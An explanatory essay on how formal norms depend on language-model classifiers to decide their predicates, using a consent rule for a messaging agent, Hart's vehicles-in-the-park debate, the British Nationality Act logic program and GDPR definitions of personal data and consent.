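# The predicate grounding gap: formal norms whose conditions a language model decides

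## What does a formal norm say, and what must be decided before it can be applied?

A norm is a rule that makes an action obligatory, forbidden or permitted under stated conditions. Tax codes, airline baggage tariffs and company privacy policies contain many norms, nearly all written in ordinary prose. A norm becomes formal when somebody translates it into a language that a program can execute, and a set of formal norms is a norm base. Given the same facts, the program reaches the same conclusion every time, and a reader can check which norm led to it.

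However, the program can start only when it has the facts in the norm's terms. Someone must first decide, for example, whether a sentence counts as personal data or whether a remark counts as consent. A clerk, a lawyer or a programmer used to make these decisions, but now a language model often makes them from a description of the case. The predicate grounding gap is the difference between the exactness of a formal norm and the reliability of the model's answers. Critics say that formalization has only moved the vagueness from the rule to the model.

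### A norm about messages

Take a rule for a software agent, a program that acts on someone's behalf, in this case by writing messages. The agent must not send a message to a third party if it contains personal data about someone, unless that person has consented. In a formal language the rule might read:

$$\mathrm{violation}(m) \leftarrow \mathrm{personalData}(m,p) \land \mathrm{thirdParty}(m) \land \lnot\,\mathrm{consented}(p,m)$$

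Here $m$ stands for any message and $p$ for any person; the arrow means "if", $\land$ means "and", and $\lnot$ means "not". Everything to the right of the arrow is the antecedent, the norm's condition. It consists of three predicates, which are properties or relations that the norm names. Applying a predicate to a particular case gives an atom, such as "Maria has consented to message 17", which is true or false, whereas the predicate alone is neither.

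For one message about one person, the norm simplifies to $V = D \land T \land \lnot C$, meaning that there is a violation if the message contains personal data, the recipient is a third party, and the person has not consented. The three atoms have eight possible combinations of true and false, and exactly one is a violation. The rule engine is the program that evaluates this formula. It contains no learned judgment, and its output for a case ("violation" or "permitted") is called the verdict.

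Grounding means deciding from the evidence about a case whether an atom is true, and it happens before the engine runs. Logic programmers also use the word for replacing the variables in a rule with constants. For example, replacing $m$ with message 17, and $p$ with first Maria and then Tom, turns the norm above into two variable-free rules, one about each person. Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) use the word both ways within a few pages of *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*. Noriega, writing about online auction houses in *Regulating Virtual Interactions*, avoided the same ambiguity by keeping "grounding" for the link between terms and the world and calling a formula without variables "fully instantiated". The grounding gap concerns only the link between terms and the world.

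### From a message to a verdict

Suppose a company's scheduling agent writes to a caterer: "Please plan for eleven on Thursday. Maria Keller is back in hospital." Two days earlier Maria had written to the agent, "Feel free to tell people I'm out this week." Did the agent break the norm?

Formalization happens once, long before this message, when somebody translates the English sentence into the formula and so settles which predicates there are. Grounding is repeated for every message, and here it has to produce three truth values. A simple lookup shows that "third party" is true, because the caterer's address is not in the company directory. "Personal data" is also true, since a named woman's stay in hospital is a clear instance. Consent is harder to decide. Maria allowed the agent to tell people that she was out, but she did not mention the hospital, and by "people" she may have meant her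 colleagues. Suppose the classifier, the learned model that grounds the predicate, returns "false" for consent. Inference, the last step, is then trivial, because these three values are the only combination that makes a violation. If the classifier had returned "true", the engine would have returned "permitted" with the same precision.

Lawyers call this division of labour subsumption. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on legal AI systems, takes the scheme from the legal theorist Robert Alexy. A major premise states the rule, a minor premise (supplied by grounding) classifies the facts, and the conclusion follows by ordinary deduction.

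Engineers differ over how much of the work to give to a model. Nair and colleagues, at IBM, had a large model, Claude Opus 4.7, translate each policy once into an answer set program, a kind of logic program that handles defaults and exceptions well. For every query, another model receives a list of facts to look for, without the policy, and returns their values. An existing solver, Clingo, then derives the answer. Von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, does not use a model for formalization. Legal experts draw the statute as a tree and choose for each leaf whether to use a model, since software can, for example, work out a limitation period from the dates on file. Where a model is used, it answers yes or no, and "and" and "or" operators carry the answers up to the root.

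One of von Cossel's examples shows that the difficulty lies in deciding whether a condition holds. The German provision on incitement to hatred requires an attack (incitement, or a call for violent measures), a protected target, and suitability for disturbing the public peace. A social media post uses a slang insult for ethnic Germans and calls for them to be wiped out. This is a call for violence, and Germans count as a protected group. But according to the legal commentary that von Cossel follows, an attack on the majority population is not suited to disturbing the public peace, because the majority faces no realistic threat of exclusion. One false leaf under an "and" makes the root false, so the post is not punishable under this provision. That inference is uncontroversial, but a lawyer might well dispute the third leaf, and von Cossel presents the case as contested.

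### What an error looks like

Errors in the three steps differ in how they recur and how they can be found. If the drafter had left the person out of the formula and written only "consented(m)", a message about Maria and Tom might pass with consent from Tom alone. Every message of that sort would be open to the same mistake, however good the classifier, until someone corrected the formula. A grounding error concerns a single case. The formula is right, but the classifier has misread Maria's remark, and it may read a slightly different remark correctly next week. Rereading the norm base will not reveal the error, so one has to go back to the message. An inference error would be a bug in the rule engine, which gives the wrong verdict from the right norm and the right atoms. The same atoms reproduce it every time, and for a norm this small a person can catch it by hand.

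Nair and colleagues' results show signs of both formalization and grounding errors. On airline baggage fees, the program gave the right total for 61% of 300 queries when a small model (Granite, 8 billion parameters) extracted the facts, and for nearly all of them when a much larger one (GPT-OSS, 120 billion) did. The program and solver were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from grounding. On income tax, all four extraction models scored 31%. Models of such unequal strength are unlikely to tie, and the likeliest explanation is something they shared, either the program or the list of facts that came with it. Nair and colleagues acknowledge known gaps in the translation for some domains but do not attribute the tax figure to them.

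Exact inference also does not guarantee a single answer. In 94 of the 300 baggage cases, the solver found two or three admissible outcomes. When a passenger has several bags of different weights, the written policy does not specify which one travels free, and this affects the fee. The researchers added an instruction to take the cheapest assignment. This is a sensible choice, but the researchers made it, not the airline, when they formalized the policy.

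### Vehicles in the park

The rule engine cannot do the classifying as well. The standard explanation in legal philosophy comes from Hart (1958), *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, which imagines a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but it is unclear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or airplanes. Hart argued that a general word must have a core of settled meaning, or people could not communicate by rules, but that around the core lies a penumbra of debatable cases. Deduction cannot settle these cases. As Hart put it, "Logic is silent on how to classify particulars", so a person, whom Hart called "the classifier", must decide them.

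Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, traces the airplane example to *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), which concerned whether an airplane was a vehicle under a federal statute on moving stolen vehicles across state lines. Schauer also explains that Hart was arguing against the American legal realists, who had looked mostly at hard appeals and therefore, Hart thought, badly underestimated how determinate the law is from day to day. So Hart's example of vehicles in the park does not show that rules are hopelessly vague. A classifier that cannot reliably classify roller skates may still be right about nearly every car. How often an agent's messages fall into the penumbra would have to be measured.

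Lon Fuller objected to Hart's idea of a core in a reply in the same journal. *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (Fuller, 1958) describes patriots who want to mount a wartime truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule against vehicles should keep it out. Fuller also considers a rule against sleeping in railway stations. One man, waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning, sits upright and gently snores. Another has settled down with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. The rule is meant to stop what the second man was doing, although only the first was asleep.

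Fuller's point bears on how to build the grounding step. In the pipeline of Nair and colleagues, the extracting model is not given the policy. Such a model could correctly answer whether each man was asleep, and the engine could still reach the wrong verdict in both cases. To prevent this, whoever wrote the predicate would have had to include the purpose in it beforehand ("was using the station as a place to spend the night"). Von Cossel's design leaves more room for purpose, because the experts attach selected legal material to each leaf that the model answers.

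Hart's example illustrates open texture, a term the philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced in 1945. Bix (1991) traces the idea from Waismann and Wittgenstein to Hart's later book *The Concept of Law*. In *Open Texture and Analyticity*, Shapiro and Roberts (2019) say that a predicate has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the established use of the word nor the facts about the object determine whether the predicate applies. Waismann's example was gold. However precisely chemists define it, someone may later find a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation.

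Waismann distinguished open texture from ordinary vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people can remove most of the trouble by agreeing to call a man tall from 1.835 metres upwards, the figure Shapiro and Roberts use. Open texture cannot be removed this way because nobody knows in advance where the next doubt will arise. A park council could add bicycles and roller skates to its rule and still leave open whether it covers delivery robots. Likewise, the drafter of a formal norm can make a predicate more precise only where doubts have already come up.

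### Not knowing, and nothing left to know

Doubt about whether an atom holds can come from missing facts or from unclear meaning. If Maria had signed a consent form that lay in a cabinet the classifier could not open, whether she consented would be unknown, but opening the cabinet would settle it. With her remark about being out this week, competent people may still disagree about whether she consented, even though they can all read the remark and know who the caterer is and what the agent wrote. That makes it a borderline case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Vagueness* distinguishes relative borderline cases, which some further method of inquiry would settle, from absolute ones, which no method would. It cites Charles Sanders Peirce, who wrote in 1902 that the uncertainty of a vague proposition does not come from "any ignorance of the interpreter".

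Some philosophers, called epistemicists, dispute this. They think all vagueness is a form of ignorance, so there is a fact about Maria's consent that nobody can find out. The encyclopedia article *Knowledge and Vagueness* describes their view. The dispute matters little to someone running a norm base, because on either view searching the files helps with the unopened cabinet but not with the remark.

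Nair and colleagues draw a related distinction between criteria that rest on knowledge, such as the weight of a bag, and criteria that rest on belief, such as whether the writer of a message intended harm. The two distinctions overlap but are not the same. What a writer intended may be a definite fact that the text does not reveal, and a classifier that gets it wrong has made a factual mistake. If the doubt is over whether a sarcastic insult counts as "harm", it is much less clear what a mistake would be.

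### Why older systems seldom met the problem

Researchers were writing formal norms for software agents long before language models, and classifying cases at run time gave them little trouble because the agents acted only through channels the designers had built. In Noriega's electronic institutions, online environments modelled on a fish auction in the Catalan port of Blanes, only what an agent utters inside the institution has any effect. A buyer in the auction hall bids by saying "mine" to stop the falling price, and nothing else counts as a bid. The software version works the same way with messages of fixed types, so the atom "this buyer has bid" is true because the platform recorded a bid. People had done the interpreting beforehand, when they designed the message types and, as *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) points out, encoded the norms in logic by hand.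 Agents built on language models act largely through free text. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), a survey that compares the two generations, describes the older interface between agent and environment as formal and explicit and the newer one as semantic and implicit, more flexible but harder to predict and verify. When a language-model agent writes to a caterer, the platform records that it sent an e-mail, but not whether it disclosed personal data without consent. Recent work sometimes assumes that such classification is already solved in order to study another question. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), a study of language-model agents that report one another for breaking norms, uses an oracle, a function assumed to be always right, that takes the transcript of an agent's behaviour and returns 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, but outside the study somebody has to build that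 function.

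## Do formal rules only move vagueness from the rule to the classifier?

Whoever sets out to build that function meets an objection older than language models. Critics argue that a formal norm is exact only because its author has left the hard part out. The hard part returns, as vague as before, when somebody has to say whether the norm's words fit the case. The argument runs in five steps:

1. The verdict depends on the truth values of its atoms.
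2. The norm base does not fix when its basic predicates apply.
3. Defining a predicate by means of others only postpones the matter, because every chain of definitions stops at predicates that nobody has defined.
4. Where agents act in free text, a learned model decides whether those undefined predicates apply.
5. So the verdict is no more determinate than the classifier.

The message about Maria Keller fits this pattern. The formula uses the word "consented" but does not define it. A drafter could add that a person has consented if she made a statement that covers the disclosure. The classifier would then have to decide whether "Feel free to tell people I'm out this week" covers disclosing a hospital stay, so the same doubt would remain.

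Even if the first four statements hold, the conclusion is slightly too strong. If the agent had written to a colleague instead of a caterer, the norm would have permitted the message whatever Maria meant, because a conjunction with one false atom is false. Doubt about an atom makes the verdict doubtful only when the atom is pivotal, meaning that reversing its truth value would change the verdict in that case.

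People draw a strong or a weak thesis from the argument. The strong thesis is that formalization only relocates vagueness, so whatever was unclear in the prose rule is still unclear in the classifier. The weak thesis is that formalization relocates some of the vagueness and removes some. The weak thesis requires only that some basic predicates are vague and that a model decides them. The strong thesis requires every chain of definitions to end in a vague predicate that a model decides. It also requires that the translation cleared up nothing, so the prose must have had no unclarity in its "and", "or" and "unless". A single norm whose conditions all come down to dates on file refutes the strong thesis as a general claim. The strong thesis could still be true of a particular norm base, and one that governs free-text messages is a likely candidate.

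### The British Nationality Act as a program

The best-known test case goes back to 1983. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri et al., 1986) describes how a group at Imperial College London translated a large part of the British Nationality Act 1981 into rules in Prolog, a logic programming language. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in two months, without expert legal help. One rule makes a person a British citizen if she was born in the United Kingdom on or after the day the Act came into force and one of her parents was a British citizen on the date of her birth. To answer a question, the program keeps replacing defined concepts with their definitions until only undefined concepts remain, then prompts the user for information about those.

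Some of the undefined concepts are vague, such as being of good character or having sufficient knowledge of English. Sergot and colleagues noticed that phrases like these occur only at the lowest level of detail, while citizenship depends mostly on concrete matters such as the time and place of birth. They assumed that each vague condition was met and qualified the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." They considered rules of thumb drawn from earlier cases but chose to leave them out.

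Bench-Capon and Visser spelled out what this design implies in *Open Texture and Ontologies in Legal Information Systems*. The program treats every definition as complete, so all the open texture is in the undefined predicates, and "the onus for resolving it falls on the user". The program treats both "showed good cause for a late claim" and "aged over 65" as yes-or-no questions. Open texture appears only when people using the program answer similar questions differently. Replacing "user" with "language model" gives the relocation argument in its present form.

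They also explain why the point worried people who built legal software. Hart had concluded that deduction cannot settle cases in the penumbra, and some writers inferred that programs that work by deduction could not be applied to law at all. Builders commonly replied that they would restrict their systems to easy cases. Bench-Capon and Visser found this unsatisfactory, partly because it is hard to separate easy cases from hard ones. The same difficulty faces anyone who proposes to use a language model only for clear cases, since deciding that a case is clear is also a classification.

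Philip Leith, who attacked the Imperial College work in 1986, objected to more than the undefined predicates. He argued that legislation has to be interpreted in a social context, and that turning it into if-then statements strips out its substance at every level. In *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (2010), he blames lawyers' earlier enthusiasm for expert systems on a simplistic, rule-centred view of law. Leith associates this view with Hart, which makes it an odd thing to blame, because the relocation argument rests on Hart's penumbra. Leith is also a party to the dispute, and much of his evidence is that hardly anyone used the expert systems of the 1980s. That could have many causes, including fear of liability, which he mentions himself.

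The people who build hybrid systems today accept much of the criticism. In *Closing the Loop*, Heydari and Leowald propose to verify legal arguments formally, and they discuss the American constitutional test for whether Congress may regulate an activity. One of its questions is whether the activity is economic in nature, which they write takes "a judgment that no formal system can supply". Their architecture is meant to guarantee that the question comes up at the right stage and that the later steps are consistent with the answer. Von Cossel likewise grants that a logic tree with a model at its leaves does not eliminate bias but "relocates it from inference to ex ante design choices", meaning the construction of the tree and the selection of legal material for each leaf. This relocation is in the opposite direction, from the model to the drafter. Both positions are versions of the weak thesis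 held by supporters of formalization.

### Harnad's dictionary

The claim that definitions run out resembles a problem in the philosophy of mind. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how symbols could mean anything to a formal system that manipulates them purely by their shape. Suppose you had to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. You would go from entry to entry without finding out what any of them meant. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it, much as cryptologists decipher ancient scripts using their first language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thought it impossible for someone with no first language.

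Adding definitions to a norm base is like adding entries to the dictionary in Harnad's example. However, Harnad was asking about meaning inside a mind, and "grounding" in his sense involves more than deciding whether an atom is true. A rule engine can apply a norm about "consent" without understanding the word, as long as it has the right truth value, and the people who read its output know what the word means.

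Harnad's own solution is also awkward for the critics. He proposed that elementary symbols should name categories, that learned feature detectors should pick out members of those categories from sensory input, and that more complex symbols should be built from the elementary ones. He suggested neural networks for the learning. This is roughly the layout of a rule engine fed by a classifier, so what looks like the weak point in the relocation argument was, for Harnad, the way to connect symbols to what they refer to. The match is imperfect because he did not want a separate symbolic module, such as a rule engine, and his detectors learned from the senses, whereas language models learn largely from text.

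Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems*, suggest treating grounding as a matter of degree and testing several properties separately. These include whether a system's interpretation matches the intended one, whether it survives paraphrases and typing errors, whether the meaning of a phrase is built systematically from its parts, and whether the system's internal states took shape because they led to success at the task. They argue that language models trained only on text match intended meanings fairly well in linguistic tasks, but have not been shaped by success in acting on the world. This lack matters little to someone who runs a norm base if the model correctly determines whether Maria consented, and still does so when she words her remark differently. The relocation argument therefore needs only Harnad's regress of definitions, and does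 not depend on whether machines can mean anything.

### What the definitions end in

The regress does stop, and in the Nationality Act program it often stops at facts that an official has recorded. The program does not define "born in the U.K.", but a birth certificate usually answers the question. A defender of the strong thesis could reply, with Waismann, that a case may one day arise that even this phrase's meaning does not settle. Such a case is possible, but it would not make ordinary births doubtful. The strong thesis therefore fails, at least for this Act, because the program's definitions often lead back to recorded facts instead of vague terms.

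Even where the last predicate is vague, a yes-or-no classifier does not quite relocate the vagueness, because vagueness is a feature of words. The classifier's output can be wrong or, in borderline cases, arbitrary, but it cannot be vague. The Nationality Act program left the open question in its answer ("if he is of good character"). Decades later, COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, described such concepts as bracketed and left for the user to confirm. The yes-or-no leaves of Von Cossel's tree allow no such "if", so a borderline case looks exactly like a clear one. The answer also depends heavily on which model is used at the leaves. With the same tree, six models identified between 14% and 91% of the posts that the reference labels marked as punishable. The "if" is lost because of how builders connect the model to the rules, and formalization does not require losing it.

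Keeping the question separate is useful even when nobody can answer it with certainty. A reader who learns that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character knows what still has to be checked. If a model were asked directly whether Peter is a citizen, it might weigh his character heavily or overlook it, and the reader could not easily tell which. Heydari and Leowald's definition of an auditable system requires that a reviewer can find the exact points where the system exercised judgment.

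But a question can be separate and still be very large. In the German provision on incitement to hatred, the element of an attack looks like one or two leaves on a tree. According to the legal commentary that von Cossel cites, applying it involves a constitutional balancing of public peace and the dignity of the people attacked against the writer's freedom of expression. Critics can fairly say that the drafter has merely moved the problem into that yes-or-no answer. How much isolation helps depends on how far the drafter has broken the question down.

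Heydari and Leowald also reply to the claim that the rules do not fix when their predicates apply. They argue that precedent keeps narrowing the penumbra. Since the Supreme Court decided *Gonzales v. Raich* in 2005, a court no longer has to decide again whether growing marijuana for personal medical use is economic in nature. A norm base that included decided cases would therefore settle more cases than a statute's text alone. Somebody must still decide whether a new case resembles the old one in the respects that mattered, though this is usually easier than the original question.

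### Who is entitled to decide

Human judges classify too, and Hart's "classifier" was a person. If needing a classifier made formal rules pointless, ordinary legal rules would be pointless as well. Courts, however, have a way to settle disputed classifications. Heydari and Leowald mention *Stewart v. Dutra Construction*, which depended on whether a dredge was a "vessel". The court of appeals followed an earlier decision about a similar construction platform and held that it was not. The Supreme Court reversed and held that it was. The lower court's judges need not have misunderstood what a dredge was. They gave reasons, a higher court had the authority to reject them, and its decision settled the matter. A language model's "yes" has no such standing. The operator can treat it as final, but the people it affects have no appeal unless the operator provides one.

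Lawmakers may also choose open wording because they want a particular person to decide later. A clause of the Nationality Act allows the Secretary of State, in the special circumstances of a particular case, to treat a period of twelve months as if it were six years. Sergot and colleagues expected trouble with this clause but found that two rules were enough. One covers the standard case, and the other applies only if the Secretary of State has decided that it should. That condition is exact, since the minister either has made the decision or has not, and a classifier could check it by reading the file. If a designer instead had the model judge whether the circumstances were special enough, the model would be exercising a power that the Act gives to the minister, and making the model more accurate would not fix that.

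The norm about messages has the same structure on a smaller scale. Maria makes the decision, so an agent that is unsure whether she agreed can ask her, which is better than relying on its own reading of her remark.

### Interpretation before any classifier runs

Contrary to the relocation argument, some of the interpreting happens during translation, before the classifier is involved. In the Nationality Act program, "parent" at first looked like a plain predicate linking two people. Then the translators reached the sections under which a man counts as the father only of his legitimate children, and under which a child can become legitimate when its parents later marry. Whether someone is a parent in the Act's sense can therefore change over time, so the translators had to add a date to the predicate and change every rule that mentioned parents.

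The Act treats a newborn found abandoned in the country as if it had been born there to a qualifying parent, unless the contrary is shown. Sergot and colleagues reasoned that the child should then be a citizen from birth. But the exact date of birth would be unknown, so they let citizenship begin on the day the child was found. They called this a reasonable approximation, and it probably is one, but it is also a small decision about what the law says, which they made before the program was applied to any case.

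Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, examined how much such decisions matter when language models do the translating. Nine models each translated ten provisions of EU law, on subjects including data protection, unfair contract terms, artificial intelligence and state aid. They turned each provision into a tree of conditions joined by logical operators, which gave 90 trees and 360 pairs of trees for the same provision. Because the trees differed in wording and level of detail, one of the nine models, Claude Opus 4.6, first matched the nodes that expressed the same legal concept, giving each pair a shared set of conditions.

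A solver then searched for every combination of truth values on which the two trees of a pair reached different results. If $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the formulas of two trees, the solver looks for assignments that make

$$f_A \oplus f_B$$

true, where $\oplus$ means that exactly one of the two is true. Suppose that one drafter formalized the norm about messages as $D \land T \land \lnot C$ and another forgot the third party and wrote $D \land \lnot C$. The formulas differ in just one situation: the message contains personal data, the recipient is not a third party, and the person has not consented. The solver would report that combination, and Vernie and Grabmair had a model turn selected combinations into short stories that a lawyer could judge.

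They excluded pairs with too little in common, which left 304. About half of these always agreed, and the other half reached opposite verdicts on at least one set of facts. Structural similarity barely predicted disagreement, with a correlation of only 0.09 between the share of the two trees that could be matched and the number of cases on which they differed. These disagreements are not grounding errors, because both trees receive the same truth values for their shared conditions. A perfect classifier would therefore not remove them.

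In one case, a company sells police forces software that infers a person's race from the shape of their face. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits certain systems that infer race from biometric data, but it contains an exception that mentions both lawfully acquired biometric datasets and law enforcement. Four of the models' trees treated law enforcement as a separate exception, which allowed the system. Four others also required the data to have been lawfully acquired, which made the system prohibited, and the ninth tree did not contain this fork. Lawyers also disagree about this sentence. Vernie and Grabmair contrast the European Commission's guidelines with a narrower reading by civil-society groups, and take no side. Each tree gives a definite answer about the police software, but the ambiguity was removed when a model chose how to connect the conditions, and the models chose differently.

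Another disagreement was a mistake. The directive on unfair contract terms protects consumers against terms that were not individually negotiated. In the scenario, a gym manager improvises a clause at the sign-up meeting to limit the gym's liability, and cannot prove that he negotiated it with the customer. Kimi K2.5 required both that the term was drafted in advance and that the supplier failed to prove negotiation, so its tree found the clause not unfair. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 let either condition suffice, which Vernie and Grabmair consider correct because the rule on the burden of proof exists to protect the consumer and does not add a requirement.

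Some of the disagreement in the study may arise because the models saw only the text of each provision, without the guidelines and case law that a lawyer would consult. A model matched the concepts, and Vernie and Grabmair could test its consistency but not its correctness. The method also cannot detect a misreading that two trees share. In the gym case, both Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1 took advance drafting as the definition of a term that was not individually negotiated, although the directive offers it only as a default case. GLM-5.1 still reached the right verdict on the gym, but its definition could fail on another contract.

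## What has to be decided to apply "personal data", "consent" and "harm"?

Once the drafters have agreed on the formula, someone still has to decide whether its atoms are true, and the facts needed differ greatly from one predicate to another. Whether a message contains personal data depends on who holds it and what else that holder can learn. Whether a person consented depends on what they did earlier, usually somewhere else. Deciding whether a message is harmful requires comparing what follows from it with what would have happened otherwise.

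The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, defines "personal data" and "consent". A company's own norm need not copy these definitions, but the company has to obey the GDPR, so a drafter has good reason to borrow them. The GDPR does not define "harm", and most of the careful work on that word is in philosophy.

### Personal data

Under Article 4(1), personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. A natural person is a human being, so a company's turnover does not count. Under one of the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, the regulation also does not cover the dead. "Identifiable" is the difficult word, and under Recital 26 it depends on all the means that the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data) or another person is reasonably likely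 to use to identify someone. What is reasonably likely depends on cost, time and the technology available at the time.

A classifier cannot identify personal data just by looking for names. "Our head of payroll is on sick leave again" names nobody, but anyone who finds the company's staff page online can supply the name. Likewise, a string of digits that means nothing to one reader may identify a person to another.

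Whether data is personal can depend partly on records another company holds and on the law about access to them. Patrick Breyer went to court because German federal institutions had stored his internet protocol address, the number allocated to his connection, when he visited their websites. A website operator cannot identify a visitor from this number alone, but the visitor's internet access provider can. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU, 2016) held that the address is personal data for the operator if the operator has legal means of obtaining the provider's information.

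The CJEU's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025) concerned comments held by two organisations. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, took charge of Banco Popular in 2017 and later invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. The SRB passed 1,104 comments to the auditing firm Deloitte, each with a random code in place of a name, and only the SRB could link a code to a person. Several commenters complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees EU institutions, reprimanded the SRB. The case fell under a parallel regulation for EU institutions, which courts are to interpret in the same way as the GDPR.

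The Court found that the comments were personal data for the SRB, because it held the key. They might not be personal data for Deloitte, provided that Deloitte could neither undo the coding nor identify who wrote them by cross-checking with other information. The same text could therefore be personal data for one holder and not for another. Chiara (2025) calls this a relative approach in the case note *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*. The SRB still lost on this point. The Court held that the duty to inform people about recipients arises when the controller collects the data, so the question must be judged from the controller's point of view, whatever Deloitte could find out later.

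For a drafter this means that the predicate in the norm about messages has too few places. It says $\mathrm{personalData}(m,p)$, with a message and a person, and leaves out the holder $h$ and the time $t$. A closer translation would be:

$$\mathrm{personalData}(m,p,h,t) \leftarrow \mathrm{relatesTo}(m,p) \land \mathrm{canIdentify}(h,p,m,t)$$

Here $\mathrm{canIdentify}$ covers what $h$ knows and what $h$ is reasonably likely to obtain from others. The translators of the British Nationality Act made a similar repair when they added a date to "parent". The drafter must also choose which holder the norm is about. Suppose the scheduling agent writes to the caterer, "Plan for eleven, one of the team is in hospital." The company knows who is in hospital, so for the company this is information about an identifiable person. The caterer may not know. A norm meant to keep secrets from outsiders might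 sensibly use the caterer's point of view, but the classifier would then need information about what the caterer knows, which the message does not contain.

The CJEU pointed out that data which are impersonal in themselves can become personal when a controller gives them to someone with the means to identify the person, so the sender's inability to identify anyone does not always settle whether data are personal. The court also said that a means of identification does not count if the risk of identification is insignificant, for instance because identifying the person would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour. Nobody has specified how many hours or euros would be disproportionate.

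The definition of personal data is itself under negotiation. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission published its Digital Omnibus proposal, which would add three sentences to Article 4(1). According to *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025), a marked-up copy of the text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, information would not be personal for an entity that cannot identify the person with means it is reasonably likely to use. Nor would it become personal for that entity merely because a later recipient could identify the person. That last addition is hard to reconcile with what the Court said about passing data to others.

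On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, agreed a position that keeps the current definition. The IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals, reported that a draft of 20 February 2026 had already removed the proposed change. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), another law firm's summary, the Council would instead add an Article 25a on when pseudonymised data (data with the identifying details replaced by codes and kept elsewhere) are personal, in line with the judgment on the SRB. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, which relays criticism from the privacy group noyb, describes the same text as narrowing the definition, so that user IDs and IP addresses would regularly fall outside the GDPR. The European Parliament had not yet adopted a position when the Council agreed its own, so the 2016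 definition is still in force.

### Consent

Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Philosophers disagree about whether consent is a state of mind or an act that communicates one. The GDPR requires an act, which helps a classifier, but the act counts only if it meets the definition's other conditions, and its wording may not show whether it does.

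Maria Keller's remark to the scheduling agent, "Feel free to tell people I'm out this week", is a statement, so it passes the simplest test of consent, that she gave some indication of it. Silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not count as an indication. Whether she made the statement freely depends on whether she could have refused without suffering for it. She was writing to her employer's agent, and Recital 43 warns against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance between the parties. Her consent was specific only if it covered the purpose for which the agent used the information, and informed only if she knew at least who would use it and why.

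So the same words can be consent in one case and not in another. In the SRB case the CJEU noted that when an organisation collects data on the basis of consent, the validity of that consent depends partly on whether the person had already received the information she is legally entitled to. If two shareholders both typed "I agree" into the SRB's form, one after reading a notice that mentioned Deloitte and the other after reading one that did not, a classifier given only what they typed could not tell them apart.

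Consent can also end. Article 7 lets people withdraw it at any time, although withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful. If $p$ is the person, $c$ the controller, $u$ the purpose and $t$ the time of sending, the atom that the norm needs is roughly:

$$\mathrm{consented}(p,c,u,t) \leftrightarrow \exists s \le t\,\big[\mathrm{agreed}(p,c,u,s) \land \lnot\exists s'\,(s < s' \le t \land \mathrm{withdrew}(p,c,u,s'))\big]$$

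In words, the person validly agreed at some time $s$ and has not withdrawn since. To be sure of this, an agent needs the whole history between $s$ and $t$, and the outgoing message seldom contains any of it. The agent may find a remark like Maria's by searching the mailbox, but it will not find a withdrawal she made by telephone. This is one reason some designers want to keep consent in a register.

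The law settles whether Maria's remark covered the hospital. A hospital stay is health data, and where an organisation relies on consent to process health data, Article 9 requires that consent to be explicit and for specified purposes. Her remark plainly falls short. Article 7 also requires the controller to be able to demonstrate consent, so doubt counts against the company. It is still doubtful whether a caterer is among the "people" the agent could tell that she was out. The GDPR also allows processing on grounds other than consent, so the company's norm, which allows no other ground, is stricter than the law in this respect.

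Regulators have had trouble with the conditions too. The EDPB, the board of Europe's data protection authorities, reissued its guidelines on consent to clarify its position on "cookie walls", which shut out visitors who refuse tracking, and on whether scrolling down a web page can express consent.

### Harm

A norm such as "do not send a message that harms anyone" has no definition of this kind behind it. Philosophers usually start from the counterfactual comparative account, on which an event harms a person if she is worse off than she would have been had it not happened. Write $W_p(m)$ for how well things go for person $p$ if the agent sends message $m$, and $W_p(\varnothing)$ for how well they go if it does not. Then $m$ harms $p$ when

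$$W_p(m) < W_p(\varnothing)$$

and the difference is the size of the harm.

The standard counterexamples involve preemption, where one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. Suppose an agent tells Maria's landlord that she is seriously ill, and he immediately decides to end her lease. A minute later a second agent, run by another company, sends him the same news. Without the first message he would have ended the lease a minute later, so the first message left her no worse off, and the second changed nothing. On the counterfactual account neither message harmed her, although she lost her home because of the first. Derek Parfit responded to such cases in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by arguing that acts can harm someone together even if none of them does so alone. That may be right, but a rule engine that checks one message at a time would allow both.

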